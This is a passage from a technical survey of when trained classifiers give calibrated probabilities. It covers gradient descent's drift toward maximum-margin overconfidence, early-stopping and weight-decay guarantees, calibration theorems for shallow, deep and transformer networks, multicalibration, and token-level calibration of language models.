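Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, work out where these steps lead when some weight vector classifies every training case correctly. With labels written as −1 and +1, they prove that

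$$w_t = \hat w \log t + \rho_t,$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector with $y_i\,\hat w^\top x_i \ge 1$ for every training case, and $\rho_t$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The weights grow without limit, but their direction settles on the maximum-margin separator, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest training case. Nothing in the loss asks for this solution. The preference comes from the algorithm, and it is the standard example of implicit bias.

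This happens because the cross-entropy of a case with a large margin is about $e^{-\text{margin}}$, so the case's influence on the next step shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. Eventually only the cases with the smallest margins still move the weights, and these cases determine the maximum-margin direction. The steps shrink like $1/t$, so after $t$ steps the weight vector's length is of order $\log t$.

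The training loss falls like $1/t$, but the distance from the limiting direction falls only like $1/\log t$. If a held-out case lies on the wrong side of the limiting separator, its loss grows like $\log t$. The held-out loss can therefore rise while the error rate is still improving. Soudry and colleagues observed this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10:

| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
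|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Their theorem covers such a network only in special cases, for example when a single layer is still learning and the pattern of active units no longer changes. They argue that the rising loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and they advise modellers to watch the validation error instead. That is reasonable for someone who needs only the predicted class, but the model did get worse for anyone who uses its probabilities. If all of the final loss came from the misclassified photographs, their average loss was about 13 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the correct class.

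### An example with noisy labels

A small example shows how a model can make good decisions but give poor probabilities. Each case has a shared feature that is +1 or −1 equally often. The label is positive with probability 0.8 when this feature is +1 and 0.2 when it is −1. Each case also has a private feature, like an ID number, which is 1 for that case and 0 for all others. With 1,000 training cases, a linear model can use the private features to fit any set of labels. Private features don't help with new cases, because the weights on those cases' private features stay at their starting value of zero.

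The table shows approximately what gradient descent does with a step size of 1, starting from zero, if exactly 800 training labels agree with the shared feature.

| Steps | Training loss | Prediction when the shared feature is +1 | Calibration error on new cases | Loss on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 3,400 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 11,600 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
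| 123,000 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 1,450,000 | 0.0004 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 1.04 |

The error rate on new cases is 20% in every row, which is the best possible. Training learns the shared weight first, because all 1,000 cases contribute to its gradient, while only one case contributes to the gradient of each private weight. At this stage the 200 exceptions keep the prediction at 0.80. The private weights then slowly memorise the exceptions, and the exceptions stop limiting the shared weight. From then on the shared weight grows like $0.6\log t$, and the prediction goes to 1.

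### Guarantees for stopping early

Wu and colleagues prove that stopping early avoids this problem for a whole family of noisy datasets. Their inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the true probability is $f^*(x) = \sigma(w_*^\top x)$. The important measure of signal is the standard deviation of the true score, $\|w_*\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{w_*^\top \Sigma w_*}$. If it is moderate, the labels are noisy. If $\Sigma$ also has rank at least $n$, the training data are nevertheless separable with probability one. (When the data are not separable, the weights stay finite and the overconfidence is the milder kind described earlier.)

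A bound on the excess logistic risk also bounds the probability estimation error and the excess error rate. The inequalities in earlier sections show that the probability estimation error is at most half the excess logistic risk, and that the excess error rate is at most twice the square root of the probability estimation error. For example, if the excess logistic risk is 0.02 nats, the excess error rate is at most 0.2.

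Their first bound allows infinitely many inputs. Rank the principal directions of the inputs by how much each contributes to the variance of the true score, and let $w_{*,k}$ be the part of $w_*$ along the first $k$. Training stops as soon as the training loss is no higher than that of $w_{*,k}$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the excess risk is then at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{1,\ \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,\|w_{*,k}\|^2\}\,\ln^2(n/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \|w_* - w_{*,k}\|_\Sigma^2.$$

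The second term is the variance of the part of the true score that $w_{*,k}$ omits. If $k$ grows slowly enough with $n$, both terms go to zero, so the early-stopped model is asymptotically calibrated for every problem of this kind.

If $w_*$ has finite length, training can continue until the loss reaches that of $w_*$, and a second theorem gives a faster rate. Suppose the variance of the inputs along the $j$th direction is $j^{-2}$. If that direction contributes $j^{-2}$ to the variance of the true score, the first theorem gives an excess risk of order $n^{-1/3}$, up to logarithms. If the contributions fall faster than $j^{-3}$, the second theorem gives $n^{-2/3}$. Since calibration error is bounded by the square root of the excess risk, halving its bound takes 64 times as much data in the first case and eight times as much in the second.

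### Why the early-stopped weights are short

Both proofs rest on one inequality. If the training loss is convex and smooth, the step size is small enough and the weights start at zero, then for every fixed vector $u$

$$\frac{\|w_t - u\|^2}{2\eta t} + \hat L(w_t) \;\le\; \hat L(u) + \frac{\|u\|^2}{2\eta t}.$$

To prove it, we follow the squared distance from $u$. Expanding the square after one step, and using convexity and the fact that each step lowers the loss, gives

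$$\|w_{t+1} - u\|^2 \;\le\; \|w_t - u\|^2 - 2\eta\,\big(\hat L(w_{t+1}) - \hat L(u)\big).$$

Adding this up over all steps gives the result, since the last training loss is the lowest.

The one-step version also explains early stopping. As long as the training loss is above $\hat L(u)$, no step moves the weights farther from $u$. They start at distance $\|u\|$ from $u$, so their length is at most $2\|u\|$ just before the loss reaches $\hat L(u)$. The next step lowers the loss to $\hat L(u)$ or below and adds little length. Linear models with short weights have a small Rademacher complexity, so their training and population losses are close. If $u$ is $w_*$ or a good approximation to it, the early-stopped model has a population loss close to $L(f^*)$.

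In the example, $w_*$ has a shared weight of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and no private weights, and its training loss is 0.5004. Gradient descent reaches that loss after 11 steps, when the model predicts 0.78. The model is then slightly underconfident, with a calibration error of about 0.02.

### What happens without stopping

If training continues indefinitely, no amount of data brings the probability estimation error to zero. Wu and colleagues consider any sequence of weight vectors whose length goes to infinity while their direction converges. In the Gaussian model, the logistic risk of such a sequence diverges, and its probability estimation error stays above $e^{-C\|w_*\|_\Sigma}$ for some constant $C$. The error persists because the predictions for almost all inputs go to 0 or 1, while many inputs have a true probability well away from both.

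Calibration error in the usual sense tends to the error rate of the limiting classifier, because when every prediction is close to 0 or 1, the gap between predictions and frequencies is close to the share of wrong predictions. In the example, this limit is 0.2. In the Gaussian model with $\|w_*\|_\Sigma = 1$, even $f^*$ misclassifies about 32% of cases, so the limit is at least about 0.32.

Fitting all the training labels can also hurt classification in some settings. Wu and colleagues study problems with about $n\ln n$ dimensions, only a few of which matter for the label, and prove a lower bound on the excess error of every linear classifier that fits all the training labels. They state a bound of order $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$, but their proof supports only $1/\ln n$, because its last step takes $1 - 1/\sqrt{1 + x}$ to be of order $\sqrt{x}$ for small $x$, when it is about $x/2$. *Minimax Optimal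 Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) obtains $1/\ln n$ for a related model, without assuming that only a few dimensions matter.

The gap between the two approaches remains exponential. Ignoring constants, the approach without early stopping would require about 22,000 cases for an excess error of 0.1, and halving that error to 0.05 would square the number, to about 485 million. With early stopping, the first bound implies that halving the excess error takes at most 16 times as much data, provided that $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ and $\|w_*\|$ stay bounded.

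Maximum-margin classifiers can be accurate in other high-dimensional settings, which is called benign overfitting. Their predicted probabilities still approach 0 or 1, so they are miscalibrated when the labels are noisy.

### Early stopping compared with a squared penalty

A penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ also keeps the weights short. Let $u_\lambda$ minimise the penalised training loss with $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$, so that more steps correspond to a weaker penalty. Using $u_\lambda$ as the comparison vector in the inequality above, Wu and colleagues obtain

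$$\|w_t - u_\lambda\| \le \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\|w_t\|.$$

The length of $w_t$ is therefore between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of $u_\lambda$, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. Both bounds hold at every step and for every smooth convex loss.

For calibration, though, a factor of 3.4 in length is large. If the penalised model predicts 0.80 and the directions agree, the theorem allows gradient descent to predict anything from 0.69 to 0.99. The actual difference can be much smaller. In the example, gradient descent predicts 0.91 after 11,600 steps, and the penalised model with the matching $\lambda$ predicts 0.87. Both methods pass through almost the same sequence of models in this example, but gradient descent moves through it faster.

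On separable data both paths eventually approach the maximum-margin direction, which is a weighted sum of the training inputs with the smallest margin, though some of these can have weight zero. If the inputs with non-zero weight span the same space as all the training inputs, the distance between the paths goes to zero when $\lambda$ is chosen suitably for each $t$. Otherwise the paths can move apart. The counterexample has two positive cases, $(\gamma, 0)$ and $(\gamma, \gamma_2)$, with $0 < \gamma_2 < \gamma < 1$. The limiting direction is the first axis, and both cases have the same margin along it. The first case alone determines that direction, so the second has weight zero and the condition fails. Both paths also drift slowly along the second axis. In the simplified version used in the proof, if the first coordinates match at time $t$, the second coordinates differ by about $(\ln\ln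 t)/\gamma_2$. This difference grows without limit, but $\ln\ln t$ is only 2.6 when $t$ is a million. By then both models are nearly certain about both cases, so the difference has little effect on calibration.

### When the true weights are unknown or the model is wrong

A modeller can't apply these stopping rules directly, because they compare the training loss with the loss at $w_*$, which is unknown. The theorems prove that a good stopping time exists but don't provide a practical way to find it.

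The calibration guarantee also depends on the logistic model being correct. Wu and colleagues note that their first risk bound still holds when the model is wrong, if $w_*$ is redefined as the best linear weights. But the loss then approaches the lowest value a logistic model can achieve instead of $L(f^*)$, so the risk bound no longer implies a small probability estimation error. In the example of logistic regression on two overlapping classes, the best logistic model has a calibration error of 0.118.

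Buna and colleagues analyse a case of this kind. Their inputs come from two Gaussian clusters centred at $\pm\mu$, one for each label, and a share $p$ of the labels is then flipped at random. With $p = 0.1$, the true probability always lies between 0.1 and 0.9, but every logistic curve that isn't flat goes outside that range. They prove that when the input variances decay quickly, stopping once the weights are four times as long as $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ gives the best possible rate for the error on new cases. This stopping rule also depends on quantities that a modeller doesn't know.

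The result is about decisions, and the early-stopped model's probabilities are less good. As $n$ grows, the model approaches the best logistic model, which makes the same decisions as $f^*$. But for $p = 0.1$ and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the best logistic model still has a calibration error of about 0.03. It is underconfident at moderate scores and overconfident at extreme ones.

### Calibration and refinement reach their minima at different times

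Modellers usually stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest. This loss is the sum of the calibration term and the refinement term, and *Rethinking Early Stopping* shows that the two can reach their minima at different epochs. The epoch with the lowest total loss may then minimise neither term.

A model with two equally common Gaussian classes makes the reason clear. The true weights are $w_* = 2\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and any linear model has two relevant properties: its confidence, $\|w\|_\Sigma$, and its expertise,

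$$a_w = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w_*}{\|w\|_\Sigma}.$$

The expertise $a_w$ depends only on the direction of $w$, and it determines both the error rate, $\Phi(-a_w/2)$, and the refinement term. The calibration term is zero exactly when confidence equals expertise. For instance, if $\|w_*\|_\Sigma = 2$ and the direction of $w$ is slightly wrong, so that $a_w = 1.8$, the error rate is 18% instead of the best possible 16%. The model is calibrated if its confidence is 1.8 and overconfident if its confidence is higher.

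When gradient descent is run on separable data, confidence starts at zero and grows without bound, while expertise never exceeds $\|w_*\|_\Sigma$. If the early direction is better than chance, the model therefore goes from underconfident to overconfident during training. When confidence overtakes expertise, the direction may still be improving or may already be getting worse.

The paper analyses penalised logistic regression to see whether the calibration term or the refinement term reaches its minimum first as the penalty weakens. The calibration term usually does when most features are about equally informative, and the refinement term usually does when there are a few informative features among many poor ones. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the calibration term reached its minimum well before the refinement term.

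The paper proposes choosing the epoch based on refinement and correcting the calibration afterwards. In the Gaussian model, temperature scaling multiplies the weights by one number, which removes the whole calibration term and leaves refinement unchanged. The paper therefore recommends stopping where the validation loss after temperature scaling is lowest. With half as many features as training cases and a best possible error rate of 10%, the theory predicts a cross-entropy 2% lower than with the usual rule. In other settings, the predicted reduction reaches 25%.

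Experiments with two kinds of network on three image datasets agree with this. Choosing the epoch by the temperature-scaled loss gave a lower test loss than choosing it by the ordinary loss, even when both final models were temperature-scaled. It also lowered the test loss more consistently than choosing by accuracy, which Soudry and colleagues recommend. On tabular data, the new rule helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 cases, but results on smaller ones were noisy. The rule needs enough validation data because it uses the same cases to fit the temperature and choose the epoch.

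*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) builds a similar order into training. The first stage trains the network's internal features to separate the classes. The second freezes them and trains only a linear classifier, with extra loss terms that penalise miscalibration. The difference in timing also appears outside classification, in models that predict the properties of atomic systems. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) reports that the ranking of held-out cases by uncertainty settled within a few dozen epochs. In one training setup, the calibration error on held-out data reached a minimum and then rose for the rest of the run.

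### Other optimisers and weight decay

Most large networks are trained with algorithms other than plain gradient descent. In the experiments of Soudry and colleagues, adding momentum did not change the limiting direction, but Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, led to a different separator. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), earlier proofs show that Adam reaches the ordinary maximum margin if the small stability constant in its update stays fixed. Without the constant, it maximises a margin that measures the weights by their largest entry. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that processing one case at a time can also change the limit, depending on the dataset. For Muon, an optimiser that updates whole weight matrices, *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) cites a proof that an exact version maximises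 a margin based on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

These results concern the direction of the weights. A different direction can change the error rate, but it does not prevent overconfidence. The lower bound of Wu and colleagues applies to any optimiser whose weights grow without limit and converge in direction. In the Gaussian model, the calibration error of any such optimiser approaches the error rate of its limiting classifier.

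Weight decay does change the outcome, because it shrinks the weights slightly at every step. For plain gradient descent it is equivalent to the squared penalty, so the weights converge to a finite length. In the example, a penalty of 1/11,600 would keep the prediction near 0.87 however long training continued. That is much better than 1 but still too high, so the strength of the decay needs tuning, as the stopping time does.

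Experiments on language models support parts of this account, though they did not measure calibration. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that removing weight decay consistently increased the length of the weights. In conventional models with a billion parameters, removing it severely worsened validation loss over 96 passes through a billion tokens but did no harm in a single pass through 96 billion, as expected, since memorisation requires repetition. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), stronger decay steadily narrowed the gap between training and validation loss.

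*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) tracked calibration error as neural networks trained and compared it with the curvature of the loss. Both rose as training approached the limit of stability for its step size, peaked at about the same time and then fell together. In the linear theory, a late fall like this occurs on the training data, where the predictions converge to the labels, but on new cases with noisy labels calibration error settles at the classifier's error rate.

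## What has been proved about the calibration of neural networks?

The guarantees for early stopping need a training loss that is convex in the weights, as it is for linear models but not for neural networks. Proving a calibration theorem for neural networks therefore requires more. The first requirement is representation, which means that the class of networks contains a good predictor, either because some network in it is close to $f^*$ or because the class is closed under adjustments of the outputs. The second is optimisation, which means that the training algorithm finds a network whose training loss is near the lowest in the class. The third is generalisation, which means that what holds on the training sample nearly holds for new cases. Many published papers prove one or two of these and assume the rest.

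### A complete proof for shallow networks

Ji and colleagues prove all three for a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons. Its logit is

$$g(x) = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j \max(0,\, w_j^\top x).$$

The signs $a_j$ are random and stay fixed. Gradient descent trains only the weight vectors $w_j$, which start as standard Gaussian vectors, and uses the whole sample at every step. The temperature $\rho$ scales the output. The inputs must be bounded, but $f^*$ can be any function, so the labels may be noisy.

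The proof compares the trained network with a reference model $g_\infty$, which has infinitely many neurons. Each neuron of the reference model switches on for the inputs that its random starting weights select, and only the linear weights applied to those inputs can vary. Let $R$ be the length of the longest of these weight vectors, or 4 if that is larger. Training runs for $1/(8\varepsilon_{\text{gd}})$ steps and keeps the network with the lowest training loss. With high probability, its excess logistic risk is at most

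$$\underbrace{L(g_\infty) - L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{(e^{\tau_1 + \tau_0} - 1)\,L(g_\infty)}_{\text{finite width}} + \underbrace{e^{\tau_1} R^2 \varepsilon_{\text{gd}}}_{\text{optimisation}} + \underbrace{e^{\tau_1}(\rho B + R)\,\tau_n}_{\text{generalisation}}.$$

Wide networks can approximate every continuous function, so the approximation term can be made arbitrarily small for any $f^*$, but a better approximation may need a larger $R$. In the finite-width term, $\tau_0$ covers both the error from using $m$ random neurons instead of infinitely many and the network's random output before training. The quantity $\tau_1$ covers the error from treating the network as linear in its weights. In the last term, $B$ limits how far the weights move from their starting values, and $\tau_n$ is of order $d^{3/2}/\sqrt n$ for $d$ inputs, up to logarithms.

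Under the earlier bounds for cross-entropy, the probability estimation error is at most $\varepsilon/2$ when the excess logistic risk is $\varepsilon$. Guaranteeing a calibration error of at most 0.1 with these bounds requires $\varepsilon \le 0.02$.

The proof works because a wide network is almost linear in its weights near their initial values. A small change in $w_j$ rarely changes which inputs switch neuron $j$ on. The training loss is then almost convex, and the inequality that bounded the norm of the early-stopped weights in the linear case applies again. For generalisation, Ji and colleagues replace the network with its linear approximation, use a bound for linear models, and convert the result back to the original network. That bound depends on how far the weights have moved and only logarithmically on the width.

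### How wide must the network be?

The required width depends on how noisy the labels are and on what the modeller knows. The table omits constants, logarithms and, for noisy labels, factors of $R$ and $d$.

| Setting | Width | Width for $\varepsilon = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ | $R^8$ | 65,536 if $R = 4$ |
| Noisy labels, known stopping radius | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ | $4 \times 10^{13}$ |
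| Noisy labels, unknown stopping radius | $\varepsilon^{-40/3}$ | $5 \times 10^{22}$ |

A known stopping radius means the modeller knows $R$ and rejects any network whose weights have moved farther than $R/\rho$. The exponent 8 comes from the choice of temperature. A lower temperature reduces the random starting output, which makes $\tau_0$ smaller, but the weights then have to move farther, which makes $\tau_1$ larger. Setting $\rho = m^{-1/8}$ balances the two at order $m^{-1/8}$, so bringing them down to $\varepsilon$ requires $m = \varepsilon^{-8}$. Without a radius, the weights may move a distance of order $\sqrt{t}/\rho$ in $t$ steps, which multiplies $\tau_1$ by about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ and raises the exponent to 40/3.

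Ji and colleagues state that about $1/\varepsilon^2$ training cases are enough in all three settings, but their formula requires more for noisy labels without a radius. In that setting, the generalisation term is of order $\sqrt{t/n}$ after $t$ steps on $n$ training cases. With about $1/\varepsilon$ steps, it falls to $\varepsilon$ only when $n$ is of order $1/\varepsilon^3$. For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, that is 125,000 cases instead of 2,500, not counting a factor of $d^3$, which is a million for $d = 100$ inputs.

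They also prove consistency, meaning that the probability estimation error goes to zero for every $f^*$ as $n$ grows. The number of steps is $n^{1-\xi}/8$ for any fixed $\xi$ between 0 and 1, so unlike the early-stopping rules for logistic regression, it does not depend on the unknown true weights. With 10,000 cases and $\xi = 1/2$, the recipe is about 12 steps for a network of about $5 \times 10^{26}$ neurons.

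The hidden features of these networks barely change during training. With a known radius and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the average neuron (in root mean square) moves by at most $R\varepsilon^3$, which is about 0.00003 for $R = 4$, while its starting length is about $\sqrt d$. The features therefore stay almost as random as they were, and training amounts to fitting a linear model on top of them. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. Most analyses of it train until the network fits every label, but with noisy labels Ji and colleagues have to stop sooner. Practical networks train all their layers and change their features a great deal, and Ji and colleagues list the effect of this on the guarantee as an open problem.

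### Is early stopping necessary?

Ji and colleagues study classification from a single numerical input with noisy labels. They prove that if a rule matches every training label and never changes its decision between two neighbouring training cases with the same label, then with high probability its error rate exceeds the best possible by at least a constant, however large the sample.

Suppose $f^*$ is 0.8 everywhere and the inputs are spread evenly. Two neighbouring cases are both negative with probability 0.04, so such a rule predicts a negative label on about 4% of the line. There it is wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%, which adds at least 0.024 to the error rate. The single-nearest-neighbour classifier is such a rule, and its error rate is 0.32 when the best possible is 0.20. Voting among a number of neighbours that grows like $\ln n$ avoids the problem.

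Since the excess error rate is at most twice the square root of the probability estimation error, the probabilities from such a rule cannot converge to $f^*$ either. But the argument depends on neighbouring cases surrounding a region, which is specific to one dimension. Ji and colleagues do not show that trained networks behave like this, or rule out that networks with many inputs can fit noisy labels and still perform well.

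### Shallow networks when the labels are nearly certain

Futami and Nitanda apply the functional-gradient method of *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* to networks with one hidden layer. Their activation function is smooth, for example a sigmoid, and gradient descent again trains only the inner weights. The optimisation result comes from earlier work by Nitanda and colleagues. It assumes that a function from the network's tangent kernel separates the training labels with margin $\gamma$. If the output is scaled by $m^{-\beta}$ and the step size is $\eta$, the dual smooth calibration error on the training data, averaged over the first $T$ steps, is at most

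$$\sqrt{\frac{K_1}{\gamma^2 T}\left(\frac{m^{2\beta - 1}}{\eta} + K_2\right)},$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are constants. The bound holds only while $T$ is at most a constant times $m\gamma^2/\eta$, so longer training needs a wider network.

Futami and Nitanda extend this to new cases with their uniform convergence theorem. With $\beta = 0$, achieving a smooth calibration error of $\varepsilon$ requires a width of order $\gamma^{-2}\varepsilon^{-3/2}$, a number of steps of order $\gamma^{-2}\varepsilon^{-1}$ and a sample size of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, up to logarithms. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the width is about 27,000, including the logarithm but ignoring constants. The theorem for noisy labels would require a width of about $3 \times 10^{18}$ for the same calibration error, even with a known stopping radius.

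The margin assumption explains much of this difference. As with kernel boosting, it can hold for large samples only if the inputs almost determine the labels. A wide network may separate noisy training labels, but its margin shrinks as training examples are added. Futami and Nitanda therefore prove results about optimisation and generalisation, but their result about representation depends on an assumption about the data.

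*Too Sharp, Too Sure* proves that, in deep networks, one quantity that depends exponentially on the margins bounds both the calibration error and a standard measure of the loss's curvature, up to constants that vary with the problem. A single binary case with margin $s$ shows why, since the residual has size $1/(1 + e^s)$ and the second derivative of the loss in the logit is $e^s/(1 + e^s)^2$, both of which are below $e^{-s}$. The result helps to explain why calibration error and curvature rose and fell together during training. It does not guarantee that the margins on new cases will become large, and with noisy labels they cannot all do so.

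### Deep networks

Bos and Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification*, study how quickly the probabilities from a deep network approach the true ones. They allow any number of classes and any depth, but they limit the number of non-zero weights and keep every weight between −1 and 1. They prove approximation and generalisation results, but they do not bound the optimisation error. It stays in their theory as $\Delta_n$, the expected difference between the training loss that the algorithm reaches and the lowest training loss of any network they allow.

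Under cross-entropy, unlike squared loss, the average excess risk of ERM over all samples can be infinite. Suppose every label is a fair coin flip, the single input is uniform between 0 and 1, and the class contains a function that predicts 0 on the left third and 1 on the right third. With probability $3^{-n}$, every training case falls in one of those thirds and has the matching label. ERM can then select this function, because its training loss is zero. Its expected loss on new cases is infinite, which makes the average excess risk infinite however small $3^{-n}$ is.

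Bos and Schmidt-Hieber avoid this by capping the logarithm of the ratio between the true and the predicted probability. If the cap is at least 2, the capped risk still bounds the Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities, so a small capped risk means the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones.

The rate depends on how often the true probabilities are very small. Suppose a network matches every true probability to within about $1/M$ and never predicts a probability below $1/M$. Then its excess squared loss is of order $1/M^2$. Its excess cross-entropy is of order $(\log M)/M^2$ if the share of inputs with a class probability below $t$ is at most proportional to $t$. Without any such condition, the bound is only of order $(\log M)/M$. Image classification may well fall under the slower rate, since the correct class is clear in most photographs.

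Optimisation and generalisation both appear in work on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Kohler and Krzyżak (2023), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized Transformer classifier*, take a weighted average of many transformer networks computed in parallel. Gradient descent minimises the logistic loss, and after each step a projection keeps the inner weights close to their random starting values. They assume that $f^*$ is a composition of functions with smoothness $p$ that each depend on at most $K$ variables. The excess error rate is then of order

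$$n^{-\min\left\{\frac{p}{2(2p + K)},\ \frac16\right\}},$$

up to logarithms. For $p = 2$ and $K = 4$ the exponent is 1/8, so halving the bound takes 256 times as much data. If almost all labels are nearly certain, the exponent doubles.

These rates apply to classification decisions. The proof first bounds the expected logistic loss, so a calibration bound probably follows, but Kohler and Krzyżak do not state one. As in the theorem for shallow networks, the inner weights stay near their starting values, so the result gives little information about transformers that learn their features.

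### Why most network sizes allow multicalibration

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* drops the requirement that any network be close to $f^*$. It uses the fact that two neural networks can be joined into a larger one.

Let $f$ be a ReLU network with $n$ nodes. An auditor is a network $c$ with $k$ nodes that takes both the input and the prediction and outputs a number between −1 and 1. If every auditor of this size has a small correlation with the residual, then $f$ is nearly calibrated on every large enough group whose membership such a network can compute. If some auditor has correlation $\beta$, adding $\beta c$ to the prediction lowers the squared loss by at least $\beta^2$, by the same calculation as for the post-processing gap. The corrected predictor is itself a ReLU network with $n + k + 2$ nodes, where the two extra nodes keep the output between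 0 and 1.

Now consider the lowest expected loss that networks of each size can achieve. If the best network with $n$ nodes has a violation larger than $\sqrt\alpha$, then going from $n$ to $n + k + 2$ nodes must lower the minimum by more than $\alpha$. The loss starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0. Along a sequence of sizes spaced $k + 2$ apart, this can therefore happen at most $1/\alpha$ times. There are $k + 2$ such sequences, so at most

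$$\frac{k + 2}{\alpha}$$

sizes can fail. For auditors with 100 nodes and a tolerated error of 0.1, that is 10,200 sizes. The true number is at most about a quarter of this, because a single node can already output the base rate, which has a squared loss of at most 1/4.

The theorem also covers ordinary calibration, where the auditor looks only at the prediction. A network with 11 nodes can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on $[0, 1]$ to within 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.0025$, at most 5,200 network sizes have an optimal network whose smooth calibration error is above 0.1, whatever the data.

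The paper argues that a modeller who picks a large size more or less at random is unlikely to hit a bad one, but the bad sizes may be consecutive. In the paper's example, a model's size is the number of input bits it may read, and the label is the majority vote of all the bits. If there are 101 bits, a model of size 100 or less leaves at least one unread. That bit is correlated with the label but not with the prediction, which gives a violation of more than 0.03. Every size from 0 to 100 therefore fails. The counting argument allows about 1,000 failures here, roughly ten times the actual number. Whether neural networks can have as many bad sizes is not known.

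Penalising network size removes the exceptions. If training minimises the expected loss plus $\alpha n/(k + 2)$ over networks of all sizes, the resulting network has at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ nodes and a multicalibration error of at most $\sqrt\alpha$.

All of this assumes that training comes within a small error of the lowest expected loss in the class, which no known algorithm guarantees for general networks. The paper notes that standard generalisation bounds would extend the theorem to a finite sample, but describes them as too loose to explain how networks behave in practice. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) reviews bounds of this type, which grow with the logarithm of the number of predictors when the class is finite. It also proves that the best possible learner needs a sample of order $1/\varepsilon^3$, up to logarithms, for a multicalibration error of $\varepsilon$.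 For an error of 0.05, that is 8,000 cases before constants and logarithmic factors.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration* also warns against concluding that optimising a neural network is enough to make it fair. Its guarantee is weaker for small groups and does not cover groups that cannot be identified from the inputs.

The following table compares these theorems.

| Result | Networks | Representation | Optimisation | Generalisation |
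|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | One hidden layer, near the starting weights | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Futami and Nitanda | One hidden layer, near-certain labels | Assumed | Proved | Proved |
| Bos and Schmidt-Hieber | Deep, few non-zero weights | Proved for smooth $f^*$ | Assumed | Proved |
| Kohler and Krzyżak | Averaged transformers, near the starting weights | Proved for smooth $f^*$ | Proved | Proved for decisions |
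| *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration* | Any depth | Proved for most sizes | Assumed | Assumed |

### Three proposed mechanisms for deep networks

None of these theorems explains why a deep network trained in the usual way should be calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues suggest three reasons why its post-processing gap might be small.

One is that the modeller could have added layers. A simple adjustment of the outputs needs few extra neurons. For example, the earlier adjustment to the logistic regression on two overlapping classes can be written as

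$$t \mapsto 2\max(0,\, t - 0.9) - 2\max(0,\, -t - 0.9),$$

which takes two ReLU neurons. If such a gain were available in a state-of-the-art network, the people training it would probably have found it by adding a layer and training again. Błasiok and colleagues turn this into an algorithm with a guarantee, for settings where optimisation is tractable. For real networks it remains an intuition, because it assumes that the modeller can retrain the last layers to the lowest possible loss.

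Another explanation is implicit regularisation. Many theorists suspect that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few cases, behaves as if it were minimising the loss plus a complexity penalty. If so, the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues on penalised loss minimisation would apply to deep networks, provided that adjusting the outputs raises the penalty only slightly. But nobody has identified the penalty, so nobody can check that condition. Linear models on separable data also give reason for caution, because their implicit bias is known exactly and leads to overconfidence on noisy labels if training continues.

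Finally, Błasiok and colleagues suggest that stochastic gradient descent can change a deep network from computing $f$ to computing an adjusted $f$ with a simple update, so training would already have made any such change that lowers the loss. They call this conjecture informal and speculative.

All three explanations concern the expected loss on new cases and do not address generalisation. Błasiok and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for models that pass once through a huge dataset, because their training and test losses are nearly the same. Earlier image classifiers memorised small datasets, so a simple adjustment could still lower their test loss even when none could lower their training loss by much. Those classifiers could therefore be badly calibrated without contradicting the theory.

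### Language models

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* applies the idea of added adjustments to language models. A language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a user cares about the meaning of the whole answer. The paper therefore groups strings with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The model's confidence is the total probability of the strings that share its most likely meaning. The model is calibrated if, among questions where its confidence is 70%, that meaning is correct 70% of the time.

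The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no reweighting of a certain kind can lower its cross-entropy. The reweighting multiplies the probability of every string with the most likely meaning by a factor $e^\tau$, where $\tau$ depends only on the confidence, and then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. An approximate version of the equivalence also holds.

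The harder question is whether a model that writes token by token can carry out such a change. Let $g_i$ be the probability, after $i$ tokens, that the finished answer will have the meaning that was most likely at the start. The reweighting multiplies the probability of the $i$th token by

$$\frac{1 + (e^\tau - 1)\,g_i}{1 + (e^\tau - 1)\,g_{i-1}}.$$

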